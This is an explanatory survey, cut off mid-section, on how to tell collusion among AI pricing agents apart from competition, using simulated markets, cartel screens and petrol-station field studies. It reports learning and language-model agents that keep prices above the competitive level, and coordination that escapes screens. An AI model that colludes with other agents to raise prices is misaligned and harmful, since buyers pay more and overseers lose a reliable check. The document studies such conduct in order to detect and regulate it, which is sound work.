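# Detecting collusion among AI pricing agents from market outcomes and agent internals

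## What collusion has to be told apart from

Algorithmic collusion, in the loosest sense, occurs when software that sets prices for competing firms keeps those prices above the competitive level. The programs need not exchange messages or be instructed to cooperate. Automated pricing is common enough for the possibility to matter. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a count of over 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, which found that more than a third of the vendors had automated their pricing by 2015. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) cites a survey which found that more than 130 companies were offering pricing software by 2021.

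Most of the evidence that pricing software can raise prices comes from simulations. There are also field studies, including studies of German petrol stations and Amazon sellers, but *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) points out that these typically cannot identify the mechanism behind the high prices. An investigator who finds two firms charging the same high price has the same problem, because several different processes can produce that result and most people would call only some of them collusion.

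### How pricing agents work

A pricing agent is software that chooses a firm's prices or bids. Most agents in this literature are reinforcement learners or language models.

A reinforcement learner starts out knowing nothing about demand. It tries prices, records the profit, and drifts towards the prices that paid. The usual specimen is Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table with one row for each situation it can be in and one column for each price it can charge. In the version that Calvano and colleagues studied there are 15 possible prices, and the situation is the pair of prices the two firms charged last round, so the table has 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate of the profit, present and future, from charging that price in that situation. After every round the agent revises the one cell it has just used:

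new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

Here α is the learning rate (often 0.15) and δ is the weight on next round's profit relative to this round's (0.95). Early on, the agent picks prices at random to fill the table. These random choices become rarer until the agent charges whichever price has the highest estimate. In a typical configuration, this takes about 850,000 rounds.

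The agent chooses its price based on last round's prices, so it can in principle learn to respond to a rival's price cut. It learns only about prices it tries.

A language-model agent needs no such training. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) gives each model a short instruction to maximise long-run profit, the firm's cost, a table of the last 20 rounds, and a note of up to 80 words that the model wrote in the previous round. The model replies with a price and a new note. Its weights never change, so anything it learns about the market is in that text. The instruction does not mention coordination or undercutting, or disclose the demand function. The agents therefore start with pricing tendencies from their general training, which differ a good deal between models. In markets with four copies of the same inexpensive model, Claude agents captured 79 percent of the available gain from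 collusion and DeepSeek agents captured 24 percent.

### The standard test market

A large share of the published results come from a single simulated market, which Calvano and colleagues set up and others have reused. Two firms sell one product each and choose their prices simultaneously, round after round. Buyers pick one of the products or neither, according to a logit formula. The share of buyers who choose firm 1 is

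q₁ = exp((a − p₁)/μ) / [exp((a − p₁)/μ) + exp((a − p₂)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ)]

where a = 2 is the quality of each product, a₀ = 0 is the appeal of buying nothing, and μ = 0.25 governs price sensitivity (a smaller μ makes buyers switch more readily). Each unit costs 1 to supply, so firm 1 earns (p₁ − 1) × q₁.

The competitive benchmark is the Nash price, at which neither firm can raise its profit in a single round by changing only its own price. A firm's one-round profit peaks where its margin equals μ/(1 − q). When both firms charge the same price, this happens at about 1.473, and each earns 0.2229. The second benchmark is the joint-profit price, which a monopolist owning both products would set. It is about 1.925, and each firm then earns 0.3375. Any price above the Nash price is supracompetitive, whatever the cause. Both benchmarks depend on the number of firms, and in Lee's four-firm version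 the Nash price is 1.33 and the joint-profit price is 2.05.

The collusion index measures where an outcome falls between the Nash benchmark, set at 0, and the joint-profit benchmark, set at 1. Two versions are in use, one computed on profits and one on prices, and they give different values. If both firms charge 1.78, the index on prices is (1.78 − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473), or 0.68. At that price, each firm sells to 41.4 percent of buyers at a margin of 0.78 and so earns 0.3230. The index on profits is therefore (0.3230 − 0.2229) / (0.3375 − 0.2229), or 0.87. The profit index is higher because price increases add less profit as the price nears its joint optimum.

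Collusion indices based on profits are easily confused with those based on prices. Calvano and colleagues report an average index of 0.85 in their baseline, based on profits. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) replicates the same market and reports 0.67, based on prices, with an average price near 1.78. The two results are nearly the same, but comparing the indices directly could suggest that the replication found much weaker collusion.

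The indices can give opposite results. If both firms' prices drifted up to 2.40, so many buyers would leave that each firm would earn only 0.201. The profit index would then be −0.19, which would suggest stronger competition than at the Nash equilibrium, while the price index would be 2.05. Lee's GPT markets behaved roughly this way, capturing none of the gain from collusion because their prices were above the joint-profit level.

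### Four routes to the same price

Tacit collusion means that high prices persist without communication because each firm expects its rival to respond to a price cut. When the two firms in the earlier example both charge 1.78, the most profitable one-round cut is to about 1.61, which raises the cutter's profit from 0.323 to 0.355 and lowers the rival's to 0.230. If the rival did not respond, the lower price would stay more profitable in every later round. But if the rival's response leaves both firms at the Nash price for even one round, the cutter earns 0.100 less in that round than it would have at 1.78, a loss about three times its gain from the cut. An agent that has learned to expect this response therefore keeps its price at 1.78.

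Competitive parallel pricing looks the same but involves no such expectation. Suppose the true cost of supply is 1.35, but the investigator believes it is 1. If both firms charge the Nash price for the true cost, 1.78, they are competing, yet the investigator computes a profit-based index of 0.87. Their prices also move together in the same round when their common supplier changes its price.

Firms also follow one another's prices because doing so is profitable in the short term. If one firm in the original market cuts its price from 1.78 to 1.61, the rival's most profitable reply in that round is about 1.53, so it cuts as well. Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, argues that this is hardly punishment, since a firm that wasn't trying to punish anyone would do the same. A response that costs the responder money in the short term is better evidence of punishment. In this market, the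 rival would have to price clearly below 1.53. At 1.43, for example, it would earn 0.271 instead of 0.282. An investigator would need good estimates of demand and cost to detect such a small difference.

In a learning failure, prices stay high because an agent never learns that a price cut would be profitable. Suppose an agent with no memory of past prices tried 1.61 early in training, when its rival happened to be experimenting at 1.45, and earned 0.196. Later it finds that 1.78 earns 0.323 and settles there. Its estimate for 1.61 is still 0.196. A cut to 1.61 would now earn 0.355, but the agent has stopped experimenting, so it will not find out. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove that with positive probability Q-learning agents lock in a high price through this kind of gap between estimated and actual profit. Their proof also applies to the competitive price,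 so the order in which the agents happen to try prices determines where they end up.

Calvano and colleagues demonstrated the failure in their 2023 note with memoryless agents selling identical products at a unit cost of 1, where the monopoly price was 2. Agents whose starting estimates were all far too high settled well above cost. Agents that experimented at random nearly always ended at the lowest feasible price above cost, about 1.07. The agents could not punish anyone in either condition. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) includes little experimentation and a rule that updates only the action just taken among the conditions for such outcomes.

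The remaining explanation is that the firms use copies of one model. Suppose both run the same deterministic learner from the same starting point. Whenever one tries 1.61, so does the other, and each earns 0.276. That is less than the 0.323 each earns at 1.78, so cutting the price looks like a mistake. Neither ever observes what happens when it cuts alone, so the pair sets prices as if one owner ran both firms, and can climb to 1.925. Bichler and colleagues found something close to this in experiments with several simple learning algorithms. Most converged to the Nash price. UCB, which chooses by a fixed formula and not by chance, kept prices high when every seller used the same version, but prices fell quickly to Nash once the experimenters mixed in a different algorithm. Two copies of a language model with the same instructions and similar data will tend to set similar prices from the first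 round, even without learning in step.

These explanations partly overlap. The lockstep learners have also failed to find a profitable price cut, so theirs is a learning failure caused by shared software. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) describes an intermediate case in which agents are slow to discover the value of the competitive action and their estimates become statistically linked. Shared software is still worth treating as a separate cause, because the natural remedy, using different software for different firms, would not correct a wrong cost estimate and might do little about two dissimilar agents that punish each other's price cuts.

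### What counts as collusion

Researchers disagree about which of these cases count as collusion. The broadest definition is based on outcomes. Bichler and colleagues adopt such a definition from Ibrahim Abada and co-authors, who define algorithmic collusion as any persistent supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without a human having designed them to.

Many economists find this too broad and define collusion by strategy. In Joseph Harrington's standard 2018 formulation, firms collude when they follow a scheme that rewards a firm for keeping to the high price and punishes it for departing from it. Calvano and colleagues take this view, partly because earlier work on Q-learning found that short-sighted agents with no memory, which could not have sustained collusion, restricted output even more than agents that could. In a 2023 note, they call collusion genuine when agents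 avoid cutting prices because they anticipate retaliation, and spurious when agents are merely missing an opportunity to earn more.

Defining collusion by optimality avoids the language of threats. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) prefers to ask whether each agent's policy is the best available reply to the other's, on the grounds that an algorithm is neither tempted nor deterred. Used as a definition, this test would count high prices as collusion only when neither agent has a better policy available. The test is demanding because an agent's alternatives include long, complicated plans as well as a single price cut.

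In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), the computer scientists Hartline, Long and Zhang define a seller as plausibly non-collusive if its own records show that its prices were close to the best for the conditions it faced. They measure this by calibrated regret, which is how much more the seller could have earned by systematically replacing each price it used with another. A 2025 follow-up, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, states that this test judges conduct by its results. If a seller flips a coin to choose between a collusive and a non-collusive algorithm and the coin picks the non-collusive one, the seller passes the audit.

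In law, collusion mostly depends on whether there was an agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act in the United States prohibits contracts and conspiracies in restraint of trade, and Dorner notes that courts usually read it as requiring evidence that firms did not act independently. *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion* (Brambilla, 2025) identifies a comparable gap in European Union law for self-learning algorithms.

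The table applies these definitions to five cases. In each row "yes" means that the definition classes the case as collusion.

| Case | Outcome | Strategy | Optimality | Regret | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents charge 1.78, each would punish a cut, and neither has a better policy | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Both charge 1.78 because neither ever found the profitable cut | yes | no | no | yes | no |
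| Both charge 1.78 and the true cost is 1.35 | no | no | no | no | no |
| One seller posts prices from a fixed high distribution and the other learns its best reply | yes | no | yes | first seller only | no |
| Two managers agree by telephone on 1.78, then both cheat down to 1.47 | no | no | no | no | yes |

The regret column shows regret in the top row, even though the agents there are behaving optimally, because the audit holds the rival's recorded prices fixed. It counts the forgone 0.032 a round as regret even when a price cut would have provoked a costly response. The audit therefore detects both tacit collusion and learning failure but can't distinguish between them.

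The case with one fixed-price seller comes from a 2025 paper by Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran and co-authors, who called it algorithmic collusion without threats. Both sellers in their model earn a constant fraction of the monopoly revenue, whereas competition would leave them almost nothing. Hartline (2026) objects to the name in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*. He argues that collusion needs at least two parties who could have acted otherwise, and that the second seller is doing what a good pricing algorithm should do. He would call the outcome non-competitive and hold only the first seller responsible.

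Real simulations do not always fit into one row. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso find that in most of their trained pairs, a one-round price cut is unprofitable once the rival has responded, which makes the prices genuinely collusive in Calvano and co-authors' sense. But they also find that the best plan against each partner would raise profit by 17.5 percent on average, so the same pairs fail the optimality standard. With a different learning algorithm, Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, finds that learned punishments make one-round cuts unprofitable in 36 percent of simulations. In the rest, the available gain is typically a few hundredths of a percent. An agent that misses so small a gain does not seem different in kind from one that misses nothing, so the genuine–spurious distinction is probably better treated as a scale.

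### Price or mechanism

The definitions reflect a disagreement about why collusion matters. Abada and co-authors, whom Bichler and colleagues quote, argue that the high price itself harms consumers, and that the harm is the same whatever policy or learning process produced it. That much is hard to dispute, since a buyer who pays 1.78 instead of 1.47 is equally worse off whether the sellers keep the price high by strategy or by mistake.

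Calvano and colleagues reply that the mechanism determines whether the problem will last. They argue that firms would soon discard software that grossly failed to optimise, so it could hardly become an antitrust concern. That argument seems weaker than it first appears, because two firms stuck at a price of 1.78 through mutual ignorance each earn 45 percent more than they would at the Nash price, and neither owner has an obvious reason to complain to the vendor. The owners would discover the failure only if one of them tried something else.

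A better reason to identify the mechanism behind high prices is that the right remedy depends on it. For memoryless agents, Calvano and colleagues found that more random experimentation brings prices closer to cost. For agents with memory, their earlier experiments found that the profit index tends to be highest when experimentation is extensive and learning is slow. Ordering firms to experiment more would therefore treat a learning failure but might worsen tacit collusion. Remedies also affect liability. In a judgment that Dorner quotes, Stephen Breyer explained that courts tolerate interdependent pricing because they cannot sensibly order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions. With pricing software, an authority could in principle impose such an order by requiring firms to remove rivals' past prices from the software's inputs. But *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free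 Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, a theoretical paper of 2026, warns that broad limits on information can also rule out algorithms that would have found the competitive price.

The price is enough to show that buyers are being harmed, but deciding whom to blame and what remedy to order requires knowing the mechanism behind it. Hartline favors more intervention. He concludes that a regulator who wants competitive prices must act against sellers who price naively as well as those who manipulate the market, though he concedes that this may be difficult in practice.

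### Counting a detector's errors

The choice of definition also affects how good a detection method appears to be. Suppose a test gives each of ten markets a suspicion score between 0 and 1. Four are collusive and score 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30. The other six are not collusive and score 0.70, 0.50, 0.40, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10. An investigator flags every market that scores above 0.55.

Recall is the share of guilty markets that the test flags, here three of four, or 75 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent markets that it flags, here one of six, or 17 percent. The two figures need to be read together, since a test that flags every market has perfect recall. Raising the threshold to 0.75 would clear all the innocent markets but cut recall to 50 percent.

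AUROC summarises the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen guilty market scores above a randomly chosen innocent one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. The ten markets form 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one guilty and one innocent market. The guilty market has the higher score in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 0.83.

Now suppose the market scoring 0.80 turns out to be a learning failure. It still counts as collusion if collusion is defined by outcome, but a definition based on strategy moves it to the innocent group, leaving three guilty cases and seven innocent ones. Under the strategy definition, with the same scores and the original threshold of 0.55, recall falls to 67 percent and the false-positive rate rises to 29 percent. The AUROC drops to 15 out of 21, or 0.71.

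## Screening prices and bids for signs of a cartel

Competition authorities have mostly found cartels through leniency programmes, which offer lighter penalties to members who confess. *Data Screening Tools in Competition Investigations* (2022), a background note for the OECD's competition committee, reports that leniency applications fell by 64 percent worldwide between 2015 and 2020. Leniency would be of limited use against pricing agents anyway, since a firm whose software has learned to keep prices high may have nothing to confess. Investigators have to start from market data instead, usually with a screen, a statistical test that flags patterns more common under collusion than under competition.

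*Screens for Conspiracies and Their Multiple Applications* (Abrantes-Metz and Bajari, 2012) describes two strategies for detecting cartels. One is to look for events that are very improbable unless firms coordinate. In the 1950s, seven firms each bid exactly $198,438.24 to install conductor cable for the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US public utility. The other is to compare a market with a control group. In the 1980s, when organised crime rigged bids for large concrete contracts in New York, concrete cost 70 percent more there than in other American cities, far more than the city's usual premium.

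### Running a screen

The investigator first defines the market, meaning the products and places between which buyers would readily switch. For petrol, that might be all the stations within a few minutes' drive of each other. The investigator then needs prices or bids, each with its seller and time, and a record of anything besides collusion that could move prices, such as wholesale costs, taxes, weather and holidays. The OECD warns that even a well-designed screen fails on incomplete data.

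The choice of screen depends on the suspected scheme, because a ring that takes turns winning tenders leaves different traces than shops that hold a common price. Investigators should choose before they see any results, because if they run ten independent screens, each with a false-positive rate of 5 percent, at least one will flag a competitive market about 40 percent of the time.

To set the threshold, the investigator computes the same statistic in comparison markets that seem competitive. With 40 such markets, a threshold that only two of them exceed has an estimated false-positive rate of 5 percent. This estimate will be misleading if the comparison markets have much steadier costs than the suspect market, or a different number of sellers. If some comparison markets contain undetected cartels, the threshold will be too high.

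When a screen flags possible collusion, investigators then need to check for innocent explanations. The OECD treats this check as part of the screen, in which the investigator chooses a marker of collusion and then looks for outside shocks, such as a change in input prices, that could explain the firms' behaviour.

### Unusually steady prices

A variance screen measures how much prices move. The usual statistic is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the price divided by its average, and a low value is a possible sign of collusion.

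The idea came from a cartel that sold frozen perch fillets to the US military in the late 1980s. Abrantes-Metz and Bajari report that prices were higher and steadier during the conspiracy than after it, and responded less to changes in the cost of fresh perch. They compare a cartel to a filter that weakens cost shocks before they affect the price.

The standard simulated market from the previous section behaves this way. When the unit cost rises from 1.00 to 1.20, the Nash price rises from 1.473 to 1.650, while the joint-profit price rises from 1.925 to 1.984. Competing firms therefore pass on almost 90 percent of the increase, and a perfect cartel passes on about 30 percent. The cartel's price is already close to driving buyers out of the market, so the cartel absorbs most of the increase.

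This result depends on the shape of demand. If demand instead has a constant elasticity of 3, a 1 percent price rise always cuts sales by about 3 percent. A monopolist then charges 1.5 times its cost, so a cost increase of 0.20 raises its price by 0.30. Firms that compete the price down to cost raise theirs by only 0.20. Collusive prices would move more than competitive ones in absolute terms and equally in percentage terms, so a variance screen would not detect the collusion.

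Competitive prices can also be steady, for example because wholesale costs have not changed or because the firms sell on annual contracts. Comparing the variance of prices with the variance of costs accounts for steady costs but not for annual contracts.

### Sudden changes, and a false alarm

Prices often change abruptly when a cartel starts or stops, and investigators use structural-break screens to find those changes. The investigator splits the price series at a candidate date, fits one average (or one regression) to the data before it and another to the data after, and measures how much the split improves the fit. The standard measure is the F-statistic. The investigator repeats this for every possible date and takes the one with the highest F-statistic as the most likely break.

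Many events also cause breaks in competitive markets, including a new entrant, a tax change or a jump in costs. For example, two firms compete in the standard market and buy from the same supplier, which raises its price from 1.00 to 1.20 after week 4. Both firms charge the Nash price, rounded to 1.47 before the increase and 1.65 after it, but each moves its own price up or down by 0.02 for reasons unique to that firm.

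| Week | Cost | Price of A | Price of B | A after cost control | B after cost control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.49 | 1.49 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.45 | 1.49 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.49 | 1.45 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.45 | 1.45 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 5 | 1.20 | 1.67 | 1.67 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| 6 | 1.20 | 1.63 | 1.67 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| 7 | 1.20 | 1.67 | 1.63 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
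| 8 | 1.20 | 1.63 | 1.63 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

Suppose the investigator flags any pair of firms whose prices have a correlation above 0.80, and any break larger than 0.10. These two firms would be flagged on both counts, because their prices have a correlation of 0.95 and their average price jumps by 0.18.

The investigator then regresses price on cost, which gives price = 0.57 + 0.90 × cost, and subtracts the predicted price from the actual one. The residuals, shown in the last two columns, average zero both before and after week 4, so the break has disappeared. The correlation between them is also exactly zero, so the common supplier explains everything that looked suspicious.

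A perfect cartel with the same costs and the same small price movements charges 1.925 and then 1.984. Its members' prices have a correlation of only 0.69 and jump by 0.06, so neither screen flags them, even though the correlation screen flagged the competitors. A variance screen ranks the two pairs correctly here, with a coefficient of variation of 5.9 percent for the competitors and 1.8 percent for the cartel. Controlling for costs would reduce the cartel's correlation to zero as well, so this control can remove a reason for suspicion but can't establish that firms are competing.

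### Bids that depend on one another

Sealed tenders allow a sharper test because bidders submit without seeing each other's offers, so a competing firm cannot adjust its bid to a rival's. Once the investigator has accounted for everything the bidders all knew, the remaining variation in competing firms' bids should be independent from one firm to another.

Abrantes-Metz and Bajari describe how Robert Porter and Douglas Zona applied this to contracts for school milk in Ohio between 1980 and 1990. Porter and Zona modelled the decision to bid and the size of the bid, using the distance to the school, the number of deliveries and the location of rival suppliers. The model explained the bids of firms outside the alleged cartel fairly well. The accused firms' bids, and their decisions about whether to bid, remained highly correlated even after these controls.

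Patrick Bajari and Lixin Ye turned the idea into two tests in 2003. In the first, for conditional independence, the investigator regresses each firm's bids on its costs and the competition it faces, then checks whether the unexplained parts of two firms' bids are correlated. The second is for exchangeability, meaning that a firm should respond to a rival's circumstances in the same way whoever the rival is. If firm A bids lower when firm C has a depot near the job, it should do the same when firm B has one. But if A and B are colluding and C is not, A has no reason to bid lower because of B, and the regression coefficients for B and C will differ.

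Bajari and Ye tried this on road-repair contracts in the upper Midwest of the United States. For each of 441 bids, they had the state's cost estimate, the bidder's distance from the site and its backlog of other work. The market looked broadly competitive. The winning bid averaged 1.003 times the estimate, and winners tended to be closer and less busy than runners-up. Among the eleven largest firms, the tests rejected competition only for two that had recently been sanctioned for bid rigging.

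This result is encouraging but small. Eleven firms make 55 pairs, and if every pair met often enough to be tested at the 5 percent level, two or three should fail by chance. There is also no way to know whether all the firms that passed were innocent.

Both tests can give wrong results. If two bidders know that a local quarry has closed and the investigator does not, their bids will rise together and appear coordinated. A ring whose members each work out their competitive bid and then add 10 percent would pass both tests, because the mark-up preserves the independence of the bids and their response to rivals. Abrantes-Metz and Bajari say that a good screen should be hard for a cartel to evade, but this disguise takes little more than simple arithmetic.

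### Bids that no competing firm would make

The tests above need good data on costs. Sylvain Chassang, Kei Kawai, Jun Nakabayashi and Juan Ortner avoid that requirement in *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (2022) by looking for bids that would make no sense for a competing firm, whatever its costs.

A consistent gap between the winning bid and the next-lowest bid can be a sign of a cartel. Suppose a contractor bids 90 in each of 100 tenders and wins 40 of them, and the next-lowest bid in those 40 is never below 95. Whatever its costs, the contractor could have bid 94 every time, won the same 40 contracts and earned 4 more on each. A firm bidding in its own interest should eventually notice this, but a cartel has a reason to leave the gap, because a losing bid that comes too close might win by accident. Chassang and his colleagues found that winning bids in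 Japanese public-works tenders were often isolated in this way.

The test assumes that bidders have a reasonable idea of how their rivals bid. A newcomer or a badly trained pricing agent might leave the same gap out of ignorance, so for software the test can't easily distinguish collusion from learning failure. Conduct tests, which apply similar reasoning to posted prices using estimated demand, have the same problem.

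### Classifiers trained on known cartels

An investigator with records of past cartels can use machine learning to choose how to combine screens. Martin Huber and David Imhof did this for Swiss construction tenders in *Machine Learning with Screens for Detecting Bid-Rigging Cartels* (2019). They computed several statistics on the spread of bids in each tender, then trained classifiers on tenders they knew to be collusive or competitive.

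Two invented tenders show what such statistics detect. The bids are 100, 106, 107 and 108 in the first tender and 100, 102, 106 and 110 in the second. The coefficients of variation are similar, at 3.4 percent and 4.2 percent. But the gap between the two lowest bids, divided by the standard deviation of the losing bids, is 6 in the first tender and 0.5 in the second. The losing bids in the first tender are close together and well above the winning bid, as one would expect if the losers had never meant to win.

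Huber and Imhof's classifiers were right more than 80 percent of the time on tenders held out of the training data. They also reported that accuracy differed between collusive and competitive tenders, which matters because overall accuracy can hide such a difference. In a sample split evenly between the two, a classifier with 90 percent recall and a 30 percent false-positive rate is right 80 percent of the time, and so is one with 70 percent recall and a 10 percent false-positive rate. An authority deciding whether to raid a firm's offices would probably prefer the second, because it wrongly flags fewer competitive tenders.

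It also isn't clear how well such a classifier would work in other markets. It is trained on rigged tenders from one industry and country, and much of what it learns concerns the losing bids that ring members submit to fake competition, which two pricing agents selling on a website don't need.

### What an alarm is good for

The OECD says that screens are rarely enough to prove a breach, and that authorities mostly use them to open investigations or decide which to pursue first. Brazil's competition authority, for example, has a tool called Cérebro that searches procurement records for signs of collusion in bidding patterns, similar wording and file metadata. The authority opened its first investigation based on the tool in 2018. Authorities seldom publish their methods or success rates, partly because cartels could learn from them, so there is little public evidence on how often screens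 give wrong results.

According to Chassang and Ortner's *Regulating Collusion* (2022), plaintiffs in American courts used to use suspicious price data to get access to firms' private documents, where they might find evidence of an agreement. The Supreme Court made this harder in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) by requiring evidence of a plausible agreement and not just parallel conduct. Chassang and Ortner think good statistical screens could help plaintiffs meet the new standard, since the Court wanted to keep out frivolous suits.

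This use of screens assumes there are incriminating documents to find. If pricing agents arrived at high prices by themselves, a search of the firms' emails may turn up no evidence of an agreement. Chassang and Ortner suggest that when prices look too high but there is no sign of a conspiracy, the regulator can still try to improve competition in other ways, such as encouraging new firms to enter.

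### When software sets the prices

Pricing software weakens several of the assumptions behind these screens, most obviously the assumption that competitors' prices are independent. Competing firms' sealed bids should be independent because the bidders cannot see each other's offers, but a pricing agent on a website can check its rival's price every few minutes and has good competitive reasons to respond.

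The two competitors in the earlier table had uncorrelated prices after the cost control because neither reacted to the other's small price movements. Suppose they now install software that always chooses the most profitable price for the current round, given the rival's price. Near the Nash price in this market, that best reply moves by about 0.4 for every 1 that the rival's price moves. When A cuts its price by 0.02, B cuts its own by 0.008, A's software responds to that, and so on until the prices settle. If the firms' own price movements are still independent and equally large, the correlation after the cost control becomes 2 × 0.4 / (1 + 0.4²), or 0.69. The cost control no longer removes the correlation, even though the firms are not colluding.

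Variance screens have the opposite problem. Human cartels keep prices rigid partly because changing them means negotiating again and risks someone mistaking the change for cheating. Pricing agents don't need to meet, so they could reprice as often when colluding as when competing. In the standard simulation, the screen is useless because costs and demand never change, and trained Q-learning agents typically settle on one price or a short cycle of prices. Two agents that always charge 1.473 have the same price variance as two that always charge 1.78. Stable market shares, another marker on the OECD's list, don't distinguish collusion from competition there either, because two identical firms split the market equally at either price.

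Pricing software can raise prices without collusion, so even a clear increase after firms adopt it does not prove that they formed a cartel. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, study online retailers that reprice at different speeds and respond automatically to each other. In their model, simple algorithms can raise prices in a competitive equilibrium because a slower firm knows that the faster one will match its price cuts, so it gains less from cutting.

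### Petrol stations in Germany and Sweden

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), the best-known field study, ran into most of these problems. It examined German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. German law requires stations to disclose their prices, so the researchers had very detailed price data, but they did not know which stations used the software.

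The team inferred which stations had adopted algorithmic pricing from structural breaks in their behaviour, as Clark and Ershov (2023) explain in a summary of their accepted article. They tracked how often each station changed its price in a day, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how strongly it reacted to crude-oil shocks and to local weather. For each of these four measures, they took the week with the highest F-statistic as the break. They classified a station as an adopter if at least two of its four breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations qualified.

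That share is not very informative by itself, because every series has some week with the highest F-statistic. If four such weeks were scattered at random over three years, at least two would fall within four weeks of each other at about a quarter of stations, though requiring the breaks to be large would lower that figure. The timing is better evidence, since most of the breaks occurred in the summer of 2017, and vendors' promotional material suggests that the software was spreading then.

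The researchers also had to account for the possibility that adopters already differed from other stations. A station that expected its margins to rise might have been more willing to pay for the software. They therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a proxy for a decision by the brand's headquarters, which is less likely to reflect conditions at any one station.

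With this correction, adoption raised margins by roughly 15 percent on Clark and Ershov's account. The effect varied with the number of rivals:

| Local market | Change in margins after adoption |
|---|---|
| One station | no increase |
| Two or three stations, only some adopt | no increase |
| Two or three stations, all adopt | almost 40 percent higher than where none adopted |

The directions in the table come from the published article by Assad and colleagues, and the 40 percent comes from Clark and Ershov's summary. Other sources give different figures. The 2020 working paper by Assad and colleagues reported an average increase of 9 percent, and an increase of 28 percent in two-station markets where both adopt. MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), a notice for a webinar with Ershov, gives 30 percent for markets with two or three stations.

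The pattern across markets is more persuasive than any of the percentages. If the software merely helped stations predict demand, or if a brand happened to change its whole pricing strategy in 2017, stations with no local competitors should have shown an effect too. They did not, which suggests that the cause has something to do with competition between stations.

It does not establish what that something is. Clark and Ershov report that, in markets where every station had adopted, stations became more likely to match a competitor's price cut at once, but no more likely to follow an increase. They liken this to punishment. But as the previous section explained, a firm may follow a price cut because that is its most profitable reply, and Brown and MacKay's competitive model also involves fast responses. The researchers also could not see whether neighbouring stations used the same software.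 Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the firms.

*Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg, 2025) uses data on which algorithm each Swedish station was using and when, which the German team lacked. Only a handful of stations used AI between 2021 and 2023. After adopting it, they changed their prices much more often, and their margins were somewhat lower on average, although they charged relatively more during the afternoon peak. This need not contradict the German study, in which margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted. Friberg also found that in places with two competing stations, algorithms responded to price cuts faster than human managers did. Faster responses therefore seem to be a fairly general consequence of automation, which makes them weak evidence of collusion.

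### Screens on algorithmic sellers

Yalçın and Öztürk (2024), in *Algoritmik Anlaşmaların Tespiti* ("Detecting Algorithmic Collusion"), applied moment screens directly to algorithmic prices from an online marketplace. These screens summarise a set of prices by features such as its average, its spread and how lopsided it is. They concluded that the pricing they observed was not collusive, but limited that conclusion to the industry and period in their data. They also suggested that screens developed before autonomous pricing may not work well on it. If so, a negative result from such a screen is only mildly reassuring, because sellers colluding without rigid prices would produce the same result.

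A marketplace study cannot show whether a screen detects collusion, because nobody knows which sellers were colluding. Simulations are more promising because the experimenter can intervene on the agents to find out. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) calculates screening indicators for bidding agents trained in 18 simulated electricity markets, using the final stretch of each training run. One indicator measures whether the agents bid at similar levels, and another measures whether they change their bids together. The paper also compares each agent's bid with the bid that would have earned it the most in that round, given the other agents' bids.

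They used the results to choose markets for behavioural tests. A market qualified if its bids were stable and not all at the maximum the simulation allowed, and if at least one agent could gain in the short run by bidding differently. The last condition does much to separate collusion from competitive parallel pricing. Agents whose bids move together because each is already making its best reply have no short-run gain to give up, so the screen excludes them however closely their bids are correlated.

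Testing only the most suspicious markets is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, but it does not measure the screen's error rates, because the investigator doesn't learn how many collusive markets the screen missed. Running the same behavioural tests on a random sample of the remaining markets would let the investigator estimate the screen's recall.

Most of the screens in this section would miss one kind of coordination even with perfect cost data. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) describes agents whose bids, taken one firm at a time, are distributed exactly as they would be under competition. Only the relationship between the firms' bids is different, and running the agents on the same underlying model could be enough to produce that difference.

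## Correlated pricing between firms that share a model or an operator

Correlation between bidders can cost a seller money even when each bidder looks competitive on its own. Suppose two firms bid for an item, and each is equally likely to bid 90 or 110. If they bid independently, at least one of them bids 110 three times out of four, so the highest bid averages 105. If their bids always rise and fall together, the highest bid averages 100. In both cases, each firm bids 90 half the time and 110 half the time. Tests that use only one firm's prices therefore cannot detect coordination that lies only in the correlation between firms, however much data the investigator collects, so the investigator has to compare firms in pairs.

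### Correlating what is left over

As in the conditional-independence test for sealed tenders, the investigator predicts each firm's bids from public information, then correlates the two firms' prediction errors across all rounds in which both bid.

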